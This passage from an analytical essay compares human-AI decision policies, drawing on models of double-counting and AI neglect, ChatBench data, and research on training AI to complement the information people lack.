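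A more serious problem is that Sol, unlike GPT-4o, can run the same web searches as participants. If it is still unsure after searching, a person who searches will probably be unsure too, and may not reach the 62% accuracy that the curve gives for a prediction of 0.5. People's contribution to the best policy could then be even smaller than 0.4 points. When Sol is confident, people's own searches should more often turn up the evidence it used, giving them less reason to overrule it. The loss from having people decide every case could therefore be smaller than 3.4 points, though only a new experiment could show by how much.

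### Double-counting and a better AI

Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about automation from a different mistake, signal dependence neglect, which they call correlation neglect. In their model, a person estimates a quantity, such as the severity of an illness, and her loss is the square of her error. The person and the AI each see some of many equally informative cues and average the ones they see. An average of more cues has higher precision, which is one divided by its variance. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

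A person who double-counts weights the two averages by their precision, as if no cue appeared in both. Let t be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, h that of the person's cues, and a that of the AI's. The expected losses are:

person alone: 1/(t + h)

AI alone: 1/(t + a)

person with AI: 1/(t + h + a) + 2λa/(t + h + a)²

The first part of the last formula is the loss the person would have if she and the AI shared no cues, and the second part is the penalty for overlap. The table shows which option has the lowest loss when t and h are both 1. At these values, an AI with a precision of 1 is exactly as well informed as the person.

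| Overlap | Person alone is best (impairment) | Person with AI is best (complementarity) | AI alone is best (automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | AI precision below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

If fewer than half of the AI's cues are repeats, even a weak AI helps, because it adds more new evidence than old. If more than half are repeats, a weak AI does harm, and an organisation should withhold its output until it improves. Above a higher level of overlap (75% in this example), the person with the AI is never the best option, so the organisation should switch directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

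Amin and colleagues prove that, for any overlap above zero, automation eventually becomes the best option as the AI improves if people keep double-counting, but never does if they reason correctly. With an overlap of 67% and an AI precision of 1.3, the expected loss is 0.500 for the person alone, 0.463 if she uses the AI and double-counts, and 0.435 for the AI alone. A person who reasoned correctly would work out how much of the AI's average repeated her own cues and respond only to the rest. Her loss would be 0.427, the lowest of the four. Training people to allow for overlap would therefore delay the point at which automation becomes the best option.

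The overlap need not change as AI improves. If a better AI draws more cues at random from the same sources, the share of its cues that the person already has stays about the same. But the overlap can change when an AI gains access to new sources, as Sol did with web search.

### Adding AI neglect

Kong and colleagues extend the analysis to yes/no questions and to people who also give the AI too little weight. A person who ignores the overlap adds up

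log-odds from her own cues + b × log-odds from the AI's cues,

where b is the weight on the AI in the Grether model. They call it "trust". Let k be the AI's capability divided by the person's, where capability is proportional to the number of cues each has. Showing her the prediction improves her accuracy if

k > (b + 2λ − 2)/b,

and the AI alone is more accurate than she is with its help if

k > [2b − 1 + √((2b − 1)² + 8bλ)] / (4bλ).

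The next table applies the second formula to a person who is right 70% of the time on her own, when half of all cases are "yes". It shows how accurate the AI must be before automation does better than the person does with the AI's help.

| Weight on the AI | No overlap | 10% overlap | 50% overlap | 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 90% | 75% | 71% |
| 0.5 | Never | 82% | 73% | 70% |
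| 0.25 | 77% | 75% | 72% | 70% |

With no overlap, there is nothing to double-count, so the 77% in the bottom row comes from AI neglect alone. It occurs only when the weight is below one half, and automation is then the better choice once k exceeds 1/(1 − 2b).

A low weight can also limit the harm from double-counting, as with the radiologist in the clinic example. A person who gives a weak AI full weight can do worse than they would without it if the overlap is above 50%. With a weight of 0.5, this can happen only if the overlap is above 75%. More trust therefore helps people make better use of a strong AI, but can make them less accurate with a weak one that mostly repeats what they know.

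In this model, an AI more accurate than the person can't make her less accurate on average. The radiologists are nearly a counterexample, since CheXpert ranked cases better than most of them did but didn't improve their accuracy on average. This would fit the model only if CheXpert's predictions had given the radiologists almost no new information.

Both models compare three policies, each applied to all cases, whereas Agarwal and colleagues choose an option for each prediction. An organisation that can sort cases by prediction can automate gradually, starting with the cases that have confident predictions and delegating fewer of the rest as the AI improves.

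Keeping the person's judgement and the AI's separate doesn't remove the threshold either. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a procedure in which a person and an AI answer independently and, if they disagree, a second person decides. Nobody sees the AI's prediction, so nobody can misweigh it. But if both people are right 70% of the time and all errors are independent, the paper's formula implies that the AI alone does better once its accuracy is above about 84%. Two people who agree are right about 84% of the time, so they should not outvote an AI that is more accurate than that.

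### Evidence from multiple-choice questions

Kong and colleagues compared their model with data from ChatBench, a 2025 study in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first answered alone and said how confident they were. They then saw a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b and gave a final answer. The analysis uses 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

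AI help raised workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone (p = 0.002). Workers with Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, which is not a significant difference. The observed 3.3-point gap with GPT-4o is almost the same size as the forecast loss with Sol. It supports the prediction that people with the final say reduce accuracy when the AI is much better than they are.

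It is less clear from the data why workers under-respond. Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.285, a little over a quarter of what they should have. But the researchers measured that evidence by how often the AI got the question right over as many as 50 attempts, and the workers saw only one response. A worker who doesn't know that an AI is almost always right on a question can't weight its answer accordingly. Some of the apparent neglect may therefore result from missing information, which a calibrated prediction would supply.

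The data provide only a weak test of double-counting. One method put the overlap at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, while another put it at 48% and 37%. The first method implies that workers allowed fully for the overlap, and the second implies that they allowed for about a third of it.

Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule for cases where the worker and the AI disagreed. It chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, probably because they could read Llama's response and judge its reasoning.

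### Training AI on what people lack

If people keep double-counting the information they share with an AI, an organisation can try to reduce that overlap. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what people miss. A developer would collect people's unaided judgements on past cases and train the AI on the part of the outcome that these judgements don't explain. In Kong and colleagues' model, reducing the overlap makes people who ignore it more accurate, even if the AI gets no better.

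In the clinic example, the AI's prediction of 0.67 combined the shadow, which the radiologist had already seen, with the texture, which she couldn't see. An AI trained on the information she lacks would report only the texture, which is evidence of 2 to 1 against the disease. Her own odds were 4 to 5, so if she treated the report as separate evidence, she would arrive at odds of 2 to 5, or a probability of 0.29. This is correct, and she wouldn't have to think about overlap to get there.

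But the clinic couldn't use the same output for automation. Because half of all patients have the disease, the texture alone gives a probability of 0.33. The AI would therefore answer "no" for all 180 patients with the shadow and texture, and would be right about only 60 of them, compared with 120 if it used all its evidence. An organisation that automates some cases and shows predictions in others would need a full prediction for the cases it automates and a reduced one to show people.

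It would also need to evaluate the two outputs differently, because how accurate an AI is by itself can be a poor guide to how much it helps a person. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, using independent evidence. If one of them flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the probability of disease is 6.5%, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, the probability is 83.1%, so the AI might be very valuable to the doctor even if it is almost useless alone.

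In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) tested an early version of this approach for delegation. They used records of people's past answers to train a model both to classify cases and to choose which ones to pass to a person. Errors counted for less on cases that the model was likely to pass on, so training focused on the rest. The combined system outperformed the people alone and the model alone, both at classifying galaxies and at detecting breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes.

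Training the model this way helped most when it had limited capacity. That benefit should shrink as AI improves, because a more capable model doesn't have to trade accuracy on some cases for accuracy on others. Reducing double-counting could still help, since even a very capable AI can repeat what people already know.

An AI trained to help where people are weakest may also lose their trust. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model people who keep their own answer when they feel confident. When unsure, they follow the AI with a probability that depends on how often it agrees with their confident answers. If it disagrees with 30% of those answers, they follow it in only 70% of the cases where they are unsure. Training the AI only on the cases people find hard can make it worse on the others, so people see more disagreement and ignore its advice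 more often when they need it.

Their solution is to train two models. One imitates people's judgements and gives advice where people are likely to feel confident, while the other is trained for cases where they are likely to be unsure. In a simulation based on real data about people's accuracy and confidence in classifying images, this raised accuracy by up to 9% compared with a standard AI. But the imitating model agrees with people even when they are confidently wrong, so it can't correct those mistakes. The simulated people also never learned how the system worked. If real people noticed that the AI nearly always agreed with them when they felt sure, they would have no reason to treat its agreement as a sign of reliability, and the extra trust might not last.
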